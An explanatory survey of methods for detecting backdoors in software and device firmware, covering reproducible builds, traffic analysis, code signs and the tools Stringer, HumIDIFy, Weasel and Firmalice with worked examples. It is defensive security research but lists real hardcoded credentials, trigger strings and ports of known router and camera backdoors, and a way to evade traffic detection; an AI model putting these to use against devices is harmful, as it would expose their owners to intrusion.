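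Rebuilding with a corrupted compiler reproduces the corruption, so developers must check the compiler separately. Besides using Wheeler's method, they can build the compiler up from a very small binary. In 2023, the distribution Guix announced that it could start from a binary seed of 357 bytes, small enough for a person to read in full, and compile a series of increasingly capable tools that ends with GCC.

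Debian's developers began systematic work on reproducible builds in 2013, and well over 90 percent of its packages now pass their reproducibility tests. Debian 13, released in August 2025, includes a tool that shows users which of their installed packages an independent rebuild has confirmed. Fedora's developers estimated in early 2025 that about 90 percent of their packages were reproducible and proposed a target of 99 percent for Fedora 43, due that autumn. By default, however, Debian 13 still installs packages that nobody has managed to reproduce.

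## Searching traffic and code for signs of a backdoor

Rebuilding a program from source does not help if the backdoor is in the published source, or if the source is private, as it is for some routers. Someone then has to search for the backdoor. From 2000 onwards, researchers looked for traces that many backdoors leave, such as traffic with the rhythm of a person typing, a fixed password in the code, or a capability that a program of its kind should not need. Ordinary software leaves the same traces, so a person still has to decide which findings are harmless.

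### Typing on an unusual port

Zhang and Paxson wanted to catch intruders who had left a remote-login server on an unusual port. Their monitor passively watched the traffic on a site's internet link. Searching that traffic for common commands would be slow, because the monitor would have to read every byte. It would also miss commands that were renamed or encrypted, although encryption leaves packet arrival times visible.

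A person typing at a remote prompt produces a recognisable traffic pattern. The keystrokes come in tiny packets from the side that opened the connection. Of 2.1 million packets that users had sent through Telnet and Rlogin, two remote-login programs of the time, 79 percent carried a single byte and 99.7 percent carried 20 bytes or less. People also pause for widely varying lengths of time between keystrokes, whereas programs tend to send packets back to back.

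The obvious measure is the share of small packets in a connection. It worked badly, because in some genuine login sessions only 30 to 40 percent of the packets were small. A threshold low enough to include those sessions would also have let in a lot of other traffic. Zhang and Paxson therefore measured whether the small packets come in clusters:

```
Γ = (S − G − 1) / N
```

N is the number of packets sent in one direction, S is the number that carry 20 bytes or less, and G is the number of gaps, where one or more larger packets separate two small ones. If a person sends 20 packets, 12 of them small and grouped in four clusters, there are three gaps, so Γ = (S − G − 1)/N = (12 − 3 − 1)/20 = 0.4. A program that sends 24 packets, alternating small and large, also sends 12 small ones, but with 11 gaps, so Γ = 0. The share of small packets alone would hardly distinguish the two, since it is 60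 percent for the person and 50 percent for the program.

A second measure, α, is the share of intervals between consecutive small packets that last from 10 milliseconds to 2 seconds. The algorithm reports a connection as interactive if both Γ and α reach 0.2. It skips connections that have fewer than 8 packets or last less than 2 seconds. Zhang and Paxson concede that each threshold would be too lax on its own, but they found the combination highly effective.

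They tested the algorithm on traffic from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It missed 22 (1.5 percent) of 1,450 Telnet sessions that were long enough to analyse. It also missed 26 of 150 Rlogin sessions, but 23 of those were very short and the other three were failed logins. To count false alarms, they removed the known login, file transfer and mail delivery traffic, which left over 12,000 connections. The algorithm reported 57 of these, but 45 were mail servers that people were using interactively. That leaves at most 12 errors, about one in a thousand.

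These figures measure how well the algorithm recognises typing, but most typing on unusual ports is innocent. In 20 minutes of traffic from the University of California at Berkeley, the algorithm reported 220 connections. Zhang and Paxson examined 75 and found 19 games, 17 sessions with the online service AOL, 14 chats, 7 file transfer sessions and 3 library catalogues. They could not identify the other 15. They did not put the general algorithm into daily use at the Berkeley laboratory because tracking down each machine's manager to ask about a connection took too much time.

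Detectors for particular protocols worked better in daily use. An SSH connection, for example, begins with a fixed text that names the protocol version. A detector for that text found all 546 complete SSH connections in one recording and raised no false alarms on 16,938 other connections. An even simpler detector, which looked for a packet containing only "# ", the prompt of a Unix root shell, found some root backdoors at Berkeley. But on the same 20 minutes of traffic, the protocol detectors together flagged 334 services as backdoors that were actually 326 file servers, 7 games and a library catalogue.

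The general algorithm later became an optional script in Bro, the monitoring system Paxson had written. In *Backdoor Analyzer for interactive traffic*, Abhinay reports trying the script on login servers he had set up on random ports. It found only connections on the standard ports, because the filter Bro loaded at startup discarded all other traffic.

Thomas and Francillon did not assess this method, but their division of a backdoor into four parts helps show its limits. The monitor can observe the input source and the session of an intruder who has got in. It cannot observe the trigger or the payload, and it works only if somebody uses the backdoor while the monitor is running. A single command sent to the Tenda router produces no typing to detect. An intruder who does type can evade the algorithm with a modified Telnet client that pads every keystroke with meaningless options until the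 packet is no longer small.

### Warning signs in the code

Backdoors inside ordinary applications are even harder to spot in traffic. In their 2007 Veracode paper, Chris Wysopal and Chris Eng point out that someone using a backdoor in blogging software sends web requests much like any reader's. Running the program rarely reveals the backdoor either, unless the tester knows the secret input. Wysopal and Eng therefore proposed searching the code.

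They first distinguished three types of backdoor. A system backdoor is typically a program or setting that an intruder adds to a machine after breaking in, like the login servers that Zhang and Paxson were looking for. A cryptographic backdoor is a weakness designed into an encryption method so that its designer can read messages that use particular keys. The third type is the code-level backdoor, which they called an "application backdoor". They divided these into four kinds and suggested signs to look for in each.

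The most familiar kind of backdoor is a special credential, such as a fixed user name, password or key. To find one, an analyst lists the fixed text in the program and concentrates on text that the program compares with something. The programmer may have stored a hash, a short value computed from the password, instead of the password itself, but hashes have recognisable lengths. Written in the digits 0–9 and letters a–f, an MD5 hash is 32 characters long and a SHA-1 hash is 40. Encryption keys also have standard lengths, and they look more random than ordinary data.

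Each time Interbase started, it encrypted the backdoor's fixed password, "correct", and entered the account in its own table of users. The normal login code then accepted the account like any other, without comparing what users typed with a fixed text. One sign of the backdoor was that the encryption function received a constant, whereas programs usually encrypt passwords that somebody has typed. A search for such constants would have been less useful against Intel's NetStructure 7110, a device for speeding up encrypted web traffic. Veracode's *Detecting Certified Pre owned Software and Devices* (2009) describes its undocumented administrator password, which the device derived from the hardware address of its network port. Each device therefore had its own password, which did not need to be in the code.

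Hidden commands are the second kind. The slides from Veracode mention WIZ, a debugging command left in early versions of the mail server sendmail, and JUPE and GROK, two commands in a 1994 version of the chat program ircII that opened the user's account to outsiders. In a more recent case, the altered WordPress of 2007, the added code read two request parameters named "ix" and "iz". It ran the text of the first as PHP code and the text of the second as an operating system command. A reviewer can find such a backdoor by listing every call to functions that run text as code or commands and checking whether text from outside reaches them unfiltered, as reviewers already do when they look for accidental flaws. Comparing the parameters that a web application accepts with the fields on its pages also helps, because a parameter that matches no field needs an explanation.

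To find unintended network activity, the analyst looks at the calls that open connections or wait for them, especially those that use fixed addresses or ports. If only a binary is available, its table of imported library functions is a good place to start. A text editor that imports network functions deserves a closer look, though it may only be checking for updates, which many programs do by connecting to a fixed address.

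The fourth kind of backdoor alters a value on which security depends, as the two lines added to the Linux kernel in 2003 did. Programs contain far too many such values for anyone to check every use, so Wysopal and Eng suggest using a scanner to flag each condition that assigns a value where one would expect a comparison. C programmers often write such conditions on purpose, for example to request memory and check in the same line whether the request succeeded. The scanner can skip most of these cases by flagging only assignments of a constant. The kernel backdoor assigned the constant 0, so the scanner would still catch it.

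A mistake can look just like a backdoor. In X.Org, the software behind the graphical display on many Unix systems, a programmer meant to check a user's identity with the function geteuid but left out the parentheses that call it. The program therefore compared the function's address in memory with 0. That address is never 0, so the check always succeeded, and ordinary users could load program modules that should have been off limits. Veracode considers this probably a mistake but adds that there is no way to be certain. Wysopal and Eng admit that a scanner cannot determine intent, and they expect automatic scanning to raise many false alarms that a person has to review. In *tool to look for backdoors* (2021), Wysopal said that much of this detection relies on indicators that are "hints of backdoors".

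Wysopal and Eng gave no error rates, so we can't tell how many hints a reviewer would have to follow up for each backdoor. The rules also search for the parts of a backdoor separately. A search for fixed passwords can find a trigger, a search for network calls can find an input source, and a search for functions that run commands can find a payload. The reviewer then has to work out whether these parts belong together and whether they lead to a privileged state.

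### Scoring fixed strings

In a large program, even a search limited to fixed strings used in comparisons can produce more results than anyone will read. Thomas, Chothia and Garcia (2017) proposed ranking the strings by how much code depends on each one in *Stringer*. A string is worth an analyst's attention if a large piece of code runs only after the input matches it. Their tool, also named Stringer, ranks the strings in firmware binaries from routers, cameras and similar devices.

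Stringer must first identify the functions that compare text, because manufacturers often strip function names from their binaries. It looks for functions that take at least two arguments, one of them a fixed text, and whose result the caller tests against zero to decide which code to run next. It ranks a function higher if the program calls it repeatedly with different texts. On 50 test binaries, this method always found C's standard comparison functions, but it also picks up some other functions. In one video recorder, a function that reserves memory ranked among the likely comparison functions because programmers use its result in almost the same way.

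Next, Stringer draws a control-flow graph of each function. The nodes of this graph are blocks, runs of instructions that the processor executes from beginning to end without branching, and the arrows are the possible jumps between blocks. Stringer labels each block with the sequences of strings that the input can have matched on the way there. For a string s, the score is

```
score(s) = sum over all blocks b of   w(b) × ln(1 + p(s,b) / d(b))
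```

Here w(b) is the number of instructions in block b, p(s,b) is the fraction of b's sequences that contain s, and d(b) is the number of arrows leading into b. If a block can be reached only by matching s and has one arrow leading into it, the logarithm is ln 2, about 0.69. The logarithm gets closer to zero as the block depends less on s and as more arrows lead into it.

Take an invented login function with two fixed strings:

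```
A  compare input with "guest"
     match ------> B  (show guest page) ------------> E
     no match ---> C

C  compare input with "k7_service"
     match ------> D  (open administrator shell) ---> E
     no match --------------------------------------> E

E  (write log entry and return)
```

Suppose block B has 10 instructions, D has 40 and E has 20. The input can reach E after matching "guest", after matching "k7_service" or after matching neither, so each string occurs in one of E's three sequences. Three arrows lead into E. Blocks A and C add nothing, because the input reaches them without matching anything.

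| Block | w(b) | p(s,b) / d(b) | Added to "guest" | Added to "k7_service" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 1 / 1 | 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 40 × ln 2 = 27.73 |
| E | 20 | (1/3) / 3 | 20 × ln(10/9) = 2.11 | 20 × ln(10/9) = 2.11 |
| Total | | | 9.04 | 29.83 |

The secret string scores well above the others. Stringer adds up the scores of all the strings in a function, for a total of 38.87 here, and ranks the functions in a binary by these totals.

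The secret string ranks first only because the code behind it is long. If D just set a variable to mark the user as administrator, which might take a single instruction, "k7_service" would score 0.69 + 2.11 = 2.80 and rank far below "guest". The altered sudo has a payload like this, and backdoors that skip a login often need no more code than that.

Thomas and colleagues collected 15,438 firmware images from 30 manufacturers and unpacked 7,590 of them, which gave them 2,451,532 binaries. Stringer took 1.31 seconds per binary on average. There were too many reports to read, so they searched them for words such as "admin", "root" and "GET" (a standard web request) and examined promising binaries by hand.

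This led them to three backdoors. One was in the Q-See video recorder, which accepted the user name "admin" with any of six fixed passwords. The function that checked them ranked third among the 15,669 functions in the binary. The second was in a TRENDnet router, where the function that handles web logins contained a fixed user name and password. That function ranked eighth of 391. As far as Thomas and colleagues knew, nobody had reported either backdoor before. The third, in a Ray Sharp recorder that other companies sold under many brand names, was already public. Its fixed password scored 30.23, but the matching user name, "root", scored only 2.77.

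The ranking clearly saves work once an analyst has picked a binary. It helped less in picking these three binaries out of more than two million, since the analysts found them by searching for common login words. That search could have missed a backdoor with a less obvious user name.

High scores are also normal for harmless code that handles many commands. In a Linksys router's file server, the top function was the one that processes the standard file transfer commands. This can still be useful, because an analyst who knows the standard can look down the list for a command that does not belong. Thomas and colleagues did not give a false alarm rate. They said calculating one was infeasible because too few backdoors of the right kind were publicly known to test on. Stringer found four of the 17 backdoors in a later benchmark. *Strngr*, a public rewrite of the tool, presents the ranking as a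 starting point for manual analysis, which seems fair.

Thomas and Francillon write that Stringer covers part of the trigger and part of the payload. It ignores the input source, so the score is the same whether the compared text comes from the network or from a configuration file. It also does not distinguish privileged states, so a string that opens an administrator shell scores no higher than one that opens an equally long help page.

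### Comparing a program with its purpose

Stringer doesn't use information about a program's purpose, but an analyst who knows that purpose can check whether the program does anything else. Many devices run a small version of Linux with the same few services, such as a web server for the settings page and a Telnet server left over from development. Thomas, Garcia and Chothia described a tool for this kind of check in *HumIDIFy* in July 2017, two months before they presented Stringer. The tool identifies what kind of service a binary provides and then checks the binary against a description of what such a service should do.

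File names are a poor guide to what a binary does. Web servers in the collected firmware had names such as webs, httpd and goahead, and unpacking often lost the names. HumIDIFy instead uses a classifier, a program that learns from examples to assign labels, based on the text strings in a binary and the library functions it imports or exports. These features stay much the same when a program is compiled for different processors, while the instructions differ completely.

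Thomas and colleagues used the same firmware collection as they had for Stringer. They examined 100 images by hand and sorted 419 different binaries under 24 labels, such as "web-server" and "telnet-daemon". A classifier trained on these examples alone was right 88.5 percent of the time. Labelling more by hand would have taken too long, so they used the classifier to label binaries from another 700 images. They added those labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9 to the training examples and retrained the classifier. After eight rounds its accuracy on the enlarged set was 99.4 percent, but many of the labels in that set had come from the classifier itself.

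Thomas and colleagues got a better measure of the classifier's accuracy by testing it on 451 binaries they had labelled by hand, taken from 100 further images. It labelled 96.45 percent of them correctly. It recognised 31 of 33 web servers, but only 7 of 11 programs that assign network addresses to devices. Its confidence in a wrong label was never above 0.65. The classifier has to choose one of its labels even for a kind of program it was not trained on, so an analyst can treat low confidence as a sign that the label may be wrong.

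The label determines which profile HumIDIFy applies. An analyst writes each profile in the Binary Functionality Description Language, a small language made for this purpose. In a simple example from the paper, a web server should communicate by TCP and may read and write files, but should not use UDP or open connections to other machines. The Tenda router's web server breaks this profile by listening for UDP packets. The same behaviour would be normal in a program that looks up internet addresses, so HumIDIFy has to classify the binary first.

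To check whether a program uses UDP, the tool looks for calls to the standard function that opens a network channel and reads the number that selects the type of channel. It can do this only if the number is a constant that the program loads shortly before the call. The tool will miss a program that calculates the number in a complicated way or contains its own version of UDP. Thomas and colleagues wanted to find functions that manufacturers leave in common services, deliberately or not, and did not test the tool against someone trying to evade it.

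HumIDIFy's developers planted backdoors in a web server and a Telnet server and compiled each for different processors and with different compiler settings. The tool flagged every version. In 50 randomly chosen firmware images, it flagged nine binaries as possibly containing hidden functions, including the Tenda web server with its known backdoor. That is a short list for an analyst to check, but the experiment does not show how many backdoors the tool missed in the other binaries. The 96.45 percent figure measures how often HumIDIFy recognises the kind of service, not how often it finds a backdoor.

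Thomas and Francillon judge that HumIDIFy covers part of the input source and part of the payload but misses the trigger and the privileged state. Without the trigger, it cannot distinguish a hidden function that any stranger can activate from an unusual one that only a logged-in administrator can use. It would also have trouble detecting D-Link's user-agent backdoor, because the web server still reads a web request and returns a web page, which matches its profile.

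In his thesis, Thomas presents the two tools as complementary. HumIDIFy suits services whose proper behaviour is known in advance, while Stringer can search programs for which nobody has written a profile. Together, they partly cover the input source, the trigger and the payload. Neither detects a privileged state, so the analyst still has to follow the code by hand to find out whether a suspicious string or an unexpected network call gives a stranger access that the device should refuse.

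## How Weasel narrows the search in server programs

Stringer and HumIDIFy leave the analyst to work out where a server grants access. Felix Schuster and Thorsten Holz had addressed that problem four years earlier with a tool called Weasel. It tries to log in to a server with correct and incorrect passwords, sends it various commands and records which code runs each time. The recordings differ where the server decides whom to admit or which command to carry out. An attacker who wants to add a hidden password or command will usually put it in one of those places, so an analyst can read the code there and disable whatever does not belong.

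Schuster and Holz define a backdoor as a hidden, undocumented and unwanted program, or change to a program, that bypasses security mechanisms or does something malicious on certain triggers. Unlike Thomas and Francillon's later definition, theirs does not mention intent, so a debugging command that a technician forgot to remove counts if it is undocumented and unwanted. For many servers, an analyst can check whether a command is undocumented because a public standard lists the commands the server should understand.

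### Why the protocol must be known

Weasel searches servers for flawed authentication and for hidden commands or services. It works only on servers whose protocol (the rules for messages between client and server) someone can describe in advance.

For example, in FTP, the file transfer protocol that ProFTPD and vsFTPd use, a client sends a user name and then a password. The server replies with 230 if it has logged the user in and 530 if it has not. A program that knows these rules and has one valid account can therefore produce either an accepted or a refused login, and can tell from the reply which it got. The standard also lists the commands that may follow, and without that list there would be nothing to compare a hidden command with.

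Some protocols need more than a list of messages. SSH, for example, encrypts its traffic with fresh keys for each connection, so a tool cannot replay an old login. *WEASEL*'s public code therefore includes a slightly adapted copy of Paramiko, a library that lets Python programs act as SSH clients.

The restriction excludes a lot of software, because many devices contain servers whose protocol only the manufacturer knows. An analyst could work out such a protocol by hand and write a model of it, but that would take much of the reverse engineering that Weasel is supposed to save.

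### From recordings to a decision tree

Weasel's core algorithm, A-WEASEL, starts with a set of protocol runs, which are complete conversations with the server that differ in some chosen respect. One run might give a wrong password, while another might give the right password and then request a file. During each run, the tool records an execution trace, a list of the code the processor executed.

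A-WEASEL builds a call graph from each trace. The nodes are functions, and an arrow from one function to another means that the first called the second. Stringer's control-flow graphs, by contrast, show the jumps inside a single function. A-WEASEL then merges the call graphs into one that covers all the runs and derives a decision tree from it. Each fork in the tree is a point where the server treated some runs differently from others.

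The comparison is a variation on delta debugging, which finds the cause of a failure by narrowing down the differences between a run that fails and one that works. Weasel treats a refused login as the failure. The method requires only that the server behave differently when the password is wrong, so it works without function names and doesn't depend on what a password check looks like in machine code.

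Heuristics then pick out the forks that matter. Schuster and Holz call the code that accepts or refuses a user a decider, and the code that carries out a command a handler. Thomas and Francillon liken a decider to a trigger in their own scheme, and a handler to a payload and a privileged state together. The match is loose, since most deciders and handlers are legitimate code where a trigger or a payload would fit.

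### An FTP server with a hidden command

In an invented example, an FTP server offers three documented commands after login: LIST shows the files in a directory, RETR fetches a file and DELE deletes one. It also has an undocumented command, DBUG, which gives any logged-in user a root shell. The analyst has the binary and a valid account but doesn't know about DBUG.

Five protocol runs are enough for this small case:

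| Run | Password | Command sent | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | none | login refused |
| 2 | right | LIST | list of files |
| 3 | right | RETR | contents of a file |
| 4 | right | DELE | file deleted |
| 5 | right | XYZW (made up) | unknown command |

The traces show which functions ran. In a real binary they would probably appear only as addresses, but names make the example easier to follow:

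```
run 1   main  read_line  check_password  send_refusal
run 2   main  read_line  check_password  session  dispatch  do_list  open_data
run 3   main  read_line  check_password  session  dispatch  do_retr  open_data
run 4   main  read_line  check_password  session  dispatch  do_dele
run 5   main  read_line  check_password  session  dispatch  send_unknown
```

The combined call graph adds who called whom, and in which runs:

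| Function | Called by | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| read_line | main, session | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| check_password | main | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| send_refusal | main | 1 |
| session | main | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| dispatch | session | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| do_list | dispatch | 2 |
| do_retr | dispatch | 3 |
| open_data | do_list, do_retr | 2, 3 |
| do_dele | dispatch | 4 |
| send_unknown | dispatch | 5 |

Functions that occur in every run, such as read_line, do not separate the runs. The function session occurs in exactly the runs with an accepted login, so the server must have made up its mind just before calling it. The function open_data occurs in two runs, but only because both LIST and RETR have to send data to the client. The call graph shows that do_list and do_retr call it, so it does not get a branch of its own. What remains is this tree:

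```
all runs
 |-- 1             main -> send_refusal         login refused
 `-- 2, 3, 4, 5    main -> session              login accepted
      |-- 2        dispatch -> do_list
      |-- 3        dispatch -> do_retr
      |-- 4        dispatch -> do_dele
      `-- 5        dispatch -> send_unknown
```

At the upper fork, main branches on the value that check_password has just returned, so check_password is the decider. At the lower fork, dispatch selects among the handlers.

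The hidden command is missing from the tree because no run used it. It comes to light when the analyst turns from the traces to the code of dispatch, which the tree has singled out, and lists every way out of that function:

```
input is "LIST"   ->  do_list         run 2
input is "RETR"   ->  do_retr         run 3
input is "DELE"   ->  do_dele         run 4
input is "DBUG"   ->  do_shell        no run
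anything else     ->  send_unknown    run 5
```

One exit leads to do_shell, a function that none of the documented commands reached. The analyst reads it and finds that it opens a root shell. Many servers keep their commands in a table of names and addresses instead of a series of comparisons, but an entry that no run has used is just as easy to spot.

The traces alone could not reveal a command that nobody sent, and a search of the whole binary for code that never ran would also have turned up error messages, rarely used options and leftovers from old versions, perhaps hundreds of functions in a large server. The tree narrows the search to the unused exits of one function. Unlike Stringer's ranking, this method doesn't depend on how much code the secret word unlocks. If DBUG only set a variable marking the user as administrator, its exit from dispatch would still be the one that no run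 had taken.

### A hidden password

A fixed password leaves a fainter mark. Suppose that the server has no hidden command and that check_password reads as follows:

```
check_password(user, password):
    if password == "field-service":    # false in all five runs
        return ACCEPT
    return hash_matches(user, password)
```

Somebody who enters "field-service" gets the same session and handlers as everyone else. Thomas and Francillon treat this as a special case in which the payload is only the step into the privileged state. The tree therefore has no unexplained exit at the level of functions and looks exactly like a clean server's.

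Weasel still directs the analyst to check_password, which is much shorter than the whole program. In that function, the comparison with the fixed text gave the same result in all five runs, while the result of hash_matches changed with the password. The analyst has to read a check whose result never changes to find out whether it is a backdoor or something harmless, such as a test for an empty password or a locked account.

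Reading the code that Weasel flags takes the most work. Schuster and Holz use ordinary static and dynamic analysis to examine the suspicious paths for properties typical of backdoors. Kokkonis and colleagues, whose own tool reports inputs that may open a backdoor, rightly object that Weasel gives the analyst only sensitive functions or blocks, which the analyst must still reverse-engineer by hand. How much work this takes depends on the server. A decider of 20 lines is quick to read, but an SSH server that supports several login methods may spread its decision over many functions.

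### Disabling what should not be there

The title of Schuster and Holz's paper refers to reducing the attack surface, but finding deciders and handlers does not by itself reduce it. In the example, DBUG still works after the analysis, so someone must make the command inaccessible to shrink the attack surface.

Weasel is meant to identify and eliminate backdoors, according to its code repository. A person should confirm each finding before disabling a component, because disabling the wrong one can lock out the device's owner.

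In the invented server, the repair can be very small even without the source code. The analyst changes one address in the binary, so that the unwanted command leads to the function for unknown commands:

```
before    "DBUG"  ->  do_shell
after     "DBUG"  ->  send_unknown
```

The code of do_shell is still in the file, but the command no longer reaches it. To disable the hidden password, the analyst would change the instruction after the comparison so that the server always continues to the genuine check. The analyst could then repeat the five protocol runs to test the repaired server, which should give the same replies as the original.

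If the analyst can't tell whether a handler is legitimate, restricting it may be better than removing it. A command that looks like a maintenance tool could be limited to the local network. The operating system could also block the server from starting other programs, which would stop do_shell from opening a shell without affecting LIST, RETR and DELE. *Preventing Backdoors in Server Applications with a Separated Software Architecture* (Schuster, Rüster and Holz, 2013) examines the related idea of building servers in separate parts from the start.

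A stricter policy would allow only what the protocol runs have used, so the server would refuse every exit from dispatch that does not appear in the tree. This would disable DBUG even if nobody had discovered what it does. But it would also disable every legitimate command that the analyst forgot to include, so it suits a server with a narrow, well-understood job better than a general one.

A repaired binary would fail remote attestation, in which a device proves that it is running the expected software, until an administrator registered the binary as the new expected version. Devices that accept only software signed by their manufacturer may refuse to run it. Sasaki and Shimada (2020) point out in *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* that attestation does not protect against a backdoor that the developer built in, and they propose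 combining it with an inspection for backdoors.

### What the tests covered

Schuster and Holz tried their prototype on modified versions of ProFTPD and OpenSSH that contained real backdoors. They ran it on x86-64, the processor type of most PCs and servers, and on commercial embedded devices with MIPS32 processors, which were common in routers. According to Thomas and Francillon, some of the backdoors the prototype identified were artificial, and analysts had already found the others.

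The range of processors is encouraging because analysts have found many backdoors in devices such as routers, which a method that worked only on well-equipped servers would have missed. A router has little memory, its machine code is very different from a PC's, and its owner rarely has the source code.

The choice of backdoors limits what the tests can show. Researchers who write an artificial backdoor to test their own tool know what the tool looks for. The real backdoors are better evidence because somebody else designed them, but they were also known before the test. Success shows that Weasel can lead an analyst to the kinds of backdoor it was designed to find. Estimating how many it would miss in unfamiliar firmware would require a collection of servers whose backdoors the testers did not know. Such collections are hard to assemble because few real samples still work.

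ProFTPD also shows that listing the exits from the dispatcher is not always enough. In the version that intruders distributed in 2010, the trigger was the documented command HELP followed by a secret word. Any reasonable set of protocol runs includes HELP, so its handler is in the tree and looks legitimate. The unused exit is inside that handler, so an analyst has to repeat the procedure there by sending HELP with several ordinary arguments and listing the branches that none of them reached.

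### A backdoor on a second port

Thomas and Francillon's main objection is that Weasel has no notion of an input source. It models a single input to the program and assumes that data arriving there will eventually reveal all deciders and handlers. They compared its coverage with that of other tools, including the two from the previous section:

| Tool | Input source | Trigger | Payload | Privileged state |
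|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel | no | partly | partly | partly |
| Stringer | no | partly | partly | no |
| HumIDIFy | partly | no | partly | no |

Thomas and Francillon give the example of the Tenda router, which has a hidden UDP port that protocol runs through the web page cannot reach. If the server opens the port when it starts, the code that opens it runs before every conversation, and Weasel discards whatever the conversations it compares have in common. Thomas and Francillon did not run Weasel on the router, but their reasoning follows directly from how the tool works.

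The Tenda case is not a rarity among the eleven devices they examined. Four of the eleven backdoors have a port to themselves:

| Device | Port | What listens there | What opens the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenda router | UDP 7329 | the web server | a packet with a fixed marker and the letter x |
| Routers sold by Cisco, Netgear and others | TCP 32764 | an undocumented service | a packet in a fixed format |
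| Quanta LTE router | UDP 39889 | a separate service, appmgr | the text "HELODBG" |
| Netis router | TCP 53413 | a separate service, igdmptd | the password "netcore" |

Running Weasel once for each open port would at least make the analyst list the ports, and a port that nobody can account for is already a strong reason to investigate. Weasel itself would add little, because none of these four services uses a documented protocol. Without a model of the protocol, there are no valid requests to send, so the traces contain only refusals. Thomas and Francillon attribute the failure on the Tenda router to an incomplete model of a backdoor, not to a deficiency in the detection method. That is a little generous, because adding a second input source to the backdoor model is easy, but the method would still need valid requests to send there.

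HumIDIFy does better on the Tenda router because it can flag the use of UDP without a valid packet. An analyst with both tools could use HumIDIFy to look for unexpected channels and Weasel to examine the expected one.

Attackers reach most of the other seven backdoors through a device's ordinary web interface, where Weasel has a better chance of finding them. A 3S Vision camera accepts the fixed user name "3sadmin" with the password "27988303", a check that a decider might contain. The Q-See recorder is less certain because it takes passwords from an on-screen keyboard as well as from the network. If the same function checks both, runs over the network will lead to it. One of the two D-Link backdoors in the collection is in a PHP script that executes commands without requiring a login. Tracing machine code would mostly show the PHP interpreter at work, so the analyst would do better to read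 the script.

### Gaps in the protocol model

Even on the right port, the result depends on which runs the analyst thinks of. Some omissions only cause extra work. If the model of the invented FTP server lacked DELE, do_dele would appear beside do_shell as an exit that no run had taken. The analyst would read both functions, look up DELE in the standard and rule out do_dele as a backdoor. FTP servers support many optional commands, so an incomplete model could flag many harmless functions, but each one is quick to check.

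Leaving a login method out of the test runs is a more serious problem. SSH servers can admit users by password or by cryptographic key, and different code handles each. If every run uses a password, the tree contains the decider for passwords and nothing about keys. The tool would then not single out a backdoor in the key check, and the analyst would have no reason to look there. The XZ backdoor was of this kind, since it took over a function that sshd uses to verify keys.

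Logging in with keys would not necessarily have exposed the XZ backdoor either. The backdoor stayed inactive when somebody started sshd by hand, so an analyst who recorded the server that way would have obtained accurate traces that did not include it. Dynamic analysis always has this weakness, because a program that can detect a test can run harmlessly during it. The recording therefore has to be made under conditions as close as possible to normal use.

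Triggers that depend on earlier events or the time of day are also hard to find. A server might accept a secret command only after a particular sequence of failed logins, or only at three in the morning. The number of possible sequences grows too quickly to try them all. With 20 commands, there are 400 sequences of two and 160,000 of four. The method's static analysis is more useful here than the traces, because a clock check inside check_password is visible in the code no matter when the program runs. This works only if the attacker put the check somewhere the analyst has been told to read.

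### When the trigger is a bug

Unlike every backdoor discussed so far in this section, a buffer overflow has no exit in the code that an analyst can find and block. The jump to the attacker's code is created only during the attack, so listing the vulnerable function's exits will not reveal it.

Weasel may still help find an overflow by accident. If the overflow is in the function that checks passwords, the analyst will read that function anyway because it is a decider. While looking for fixed passwords, the analyst could notice that the code copies the user's input without checking its length. But nothing marks the flaw as suspicious, and an identical one in the code for reading file names might get no attention.

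The backdoor that Andriesse and Bos built into Nginx would be even harder for Weasel to find. It needs a malformed request header, which a model of correct protocol behaviour would not include. Adding malformed headers to the runs would bring the error-handling code into the traces, but that code would do nothing unusual unless the header left exactly the right values in memory. Reading the backdoor's two functions separately doesn't help much either, since each looks almost normal and the danger comes from the memory they share.

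For this case, Thomas and Francillon suggest searching for the backdoor's parts separately. An analyst could look for the payload by scanning the binary for shifted instruction fragments that jump to other such fragments. For the trigger, they propose symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns instead of actual values and computes what an input must contain to reach a given point. The analyst then doesn't have to guess the right header, but still has to specify which point in the program the intruder is trying to reach.

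## Finding an input that opens the backdoor

If an analyst can identify the point in a program that an intruder wants to reach, a tool may be able to find an input that reaches it. Such an input is better evidence of a backdoor than a suspicious string or an unexplained branch, because anyone can enter it and watch what the program does.

### Working back from the privileged state

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues built Firmalice to find such inputs in firmware. It needs only the firmware, whereas Weasel has to run the server on the device. The analyst first writes a security policy that specifies an action the device must never perform for a person who has not logged in. Firmalice uses the policy to identify the places in the machine code where the device performs that action, called privileged program points, and searches for inputs that reach them.

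The policy has to come from a person because the same action can be harmless on one device and a serious flaw on another. A set-top box may play video to anyone, but a security camera may not. Firmalice accepts four kinds of policy:

| Kind of policy | Example | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Output | never print "Access Granted" | what the device shows after a login |
| Behaviour | never open a file under /dev, where Linux keeps its cameras and other hardware | how the device performs the action |
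| Memory access | never touch the memory that holds the settings | the memory addresses |
| Direct | never reach the function at a given address | the code itself |

The paper explains the method with a small login program, simplified here:

```
auth(user, password):
    if user == "GO" and password == "ON":       # backdoor
        return SUCCESS
    repeat 10,000,000 times: pointless work
    if user == stored_user and password == stored_password:
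        return SUCCESS
    return FAIL

main:
    if auth(input("User: "), input("Password: ")) == SUCCESS:
        run(input("Command: "))
```

Suppose the policy forbids the device to show the prompt "Command:" to anyone who has not logged in. Firmalice works backwards from that prompt to the point where the user's input enters, keeping only the statements that affect whether the program reaches the prompt. These statements form a slice. In this example, the slice leaves out the ten million rounds of pointless work. This helps because symbolic execution may have to consider, in every round of a loop, both that the loop ends and that it continues, so the number of cases grows very quickly.

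Firmalice then runs the slice on two unknowns, u for the user name and p for the password. At each comparison it follows both outcomes and writes down what must be true of u and p for each. Two paths reach the prompt:

```
path 1    u = "GO"           and   p = "ON"
path 2    u = stored_user    and   p = stored_password
```

A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, now looks for inputs that fit each path. It finds exactly one solution for path 1 but many for path 2, because the stored user name and password aren't in the firmware and could be anything. Firmalice therefore reports path 1 as a backdoor and prints the input "GO", "ON".

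Shoshitaishvili and colleagues call this property input determinism. A login is sound if every path to the privileged point depends on something an attacker cannot work out from the firmware or from earlier communication with the device. The test doesn't depend on how the programmer wrote the login code, and it also detects devices with no login check.

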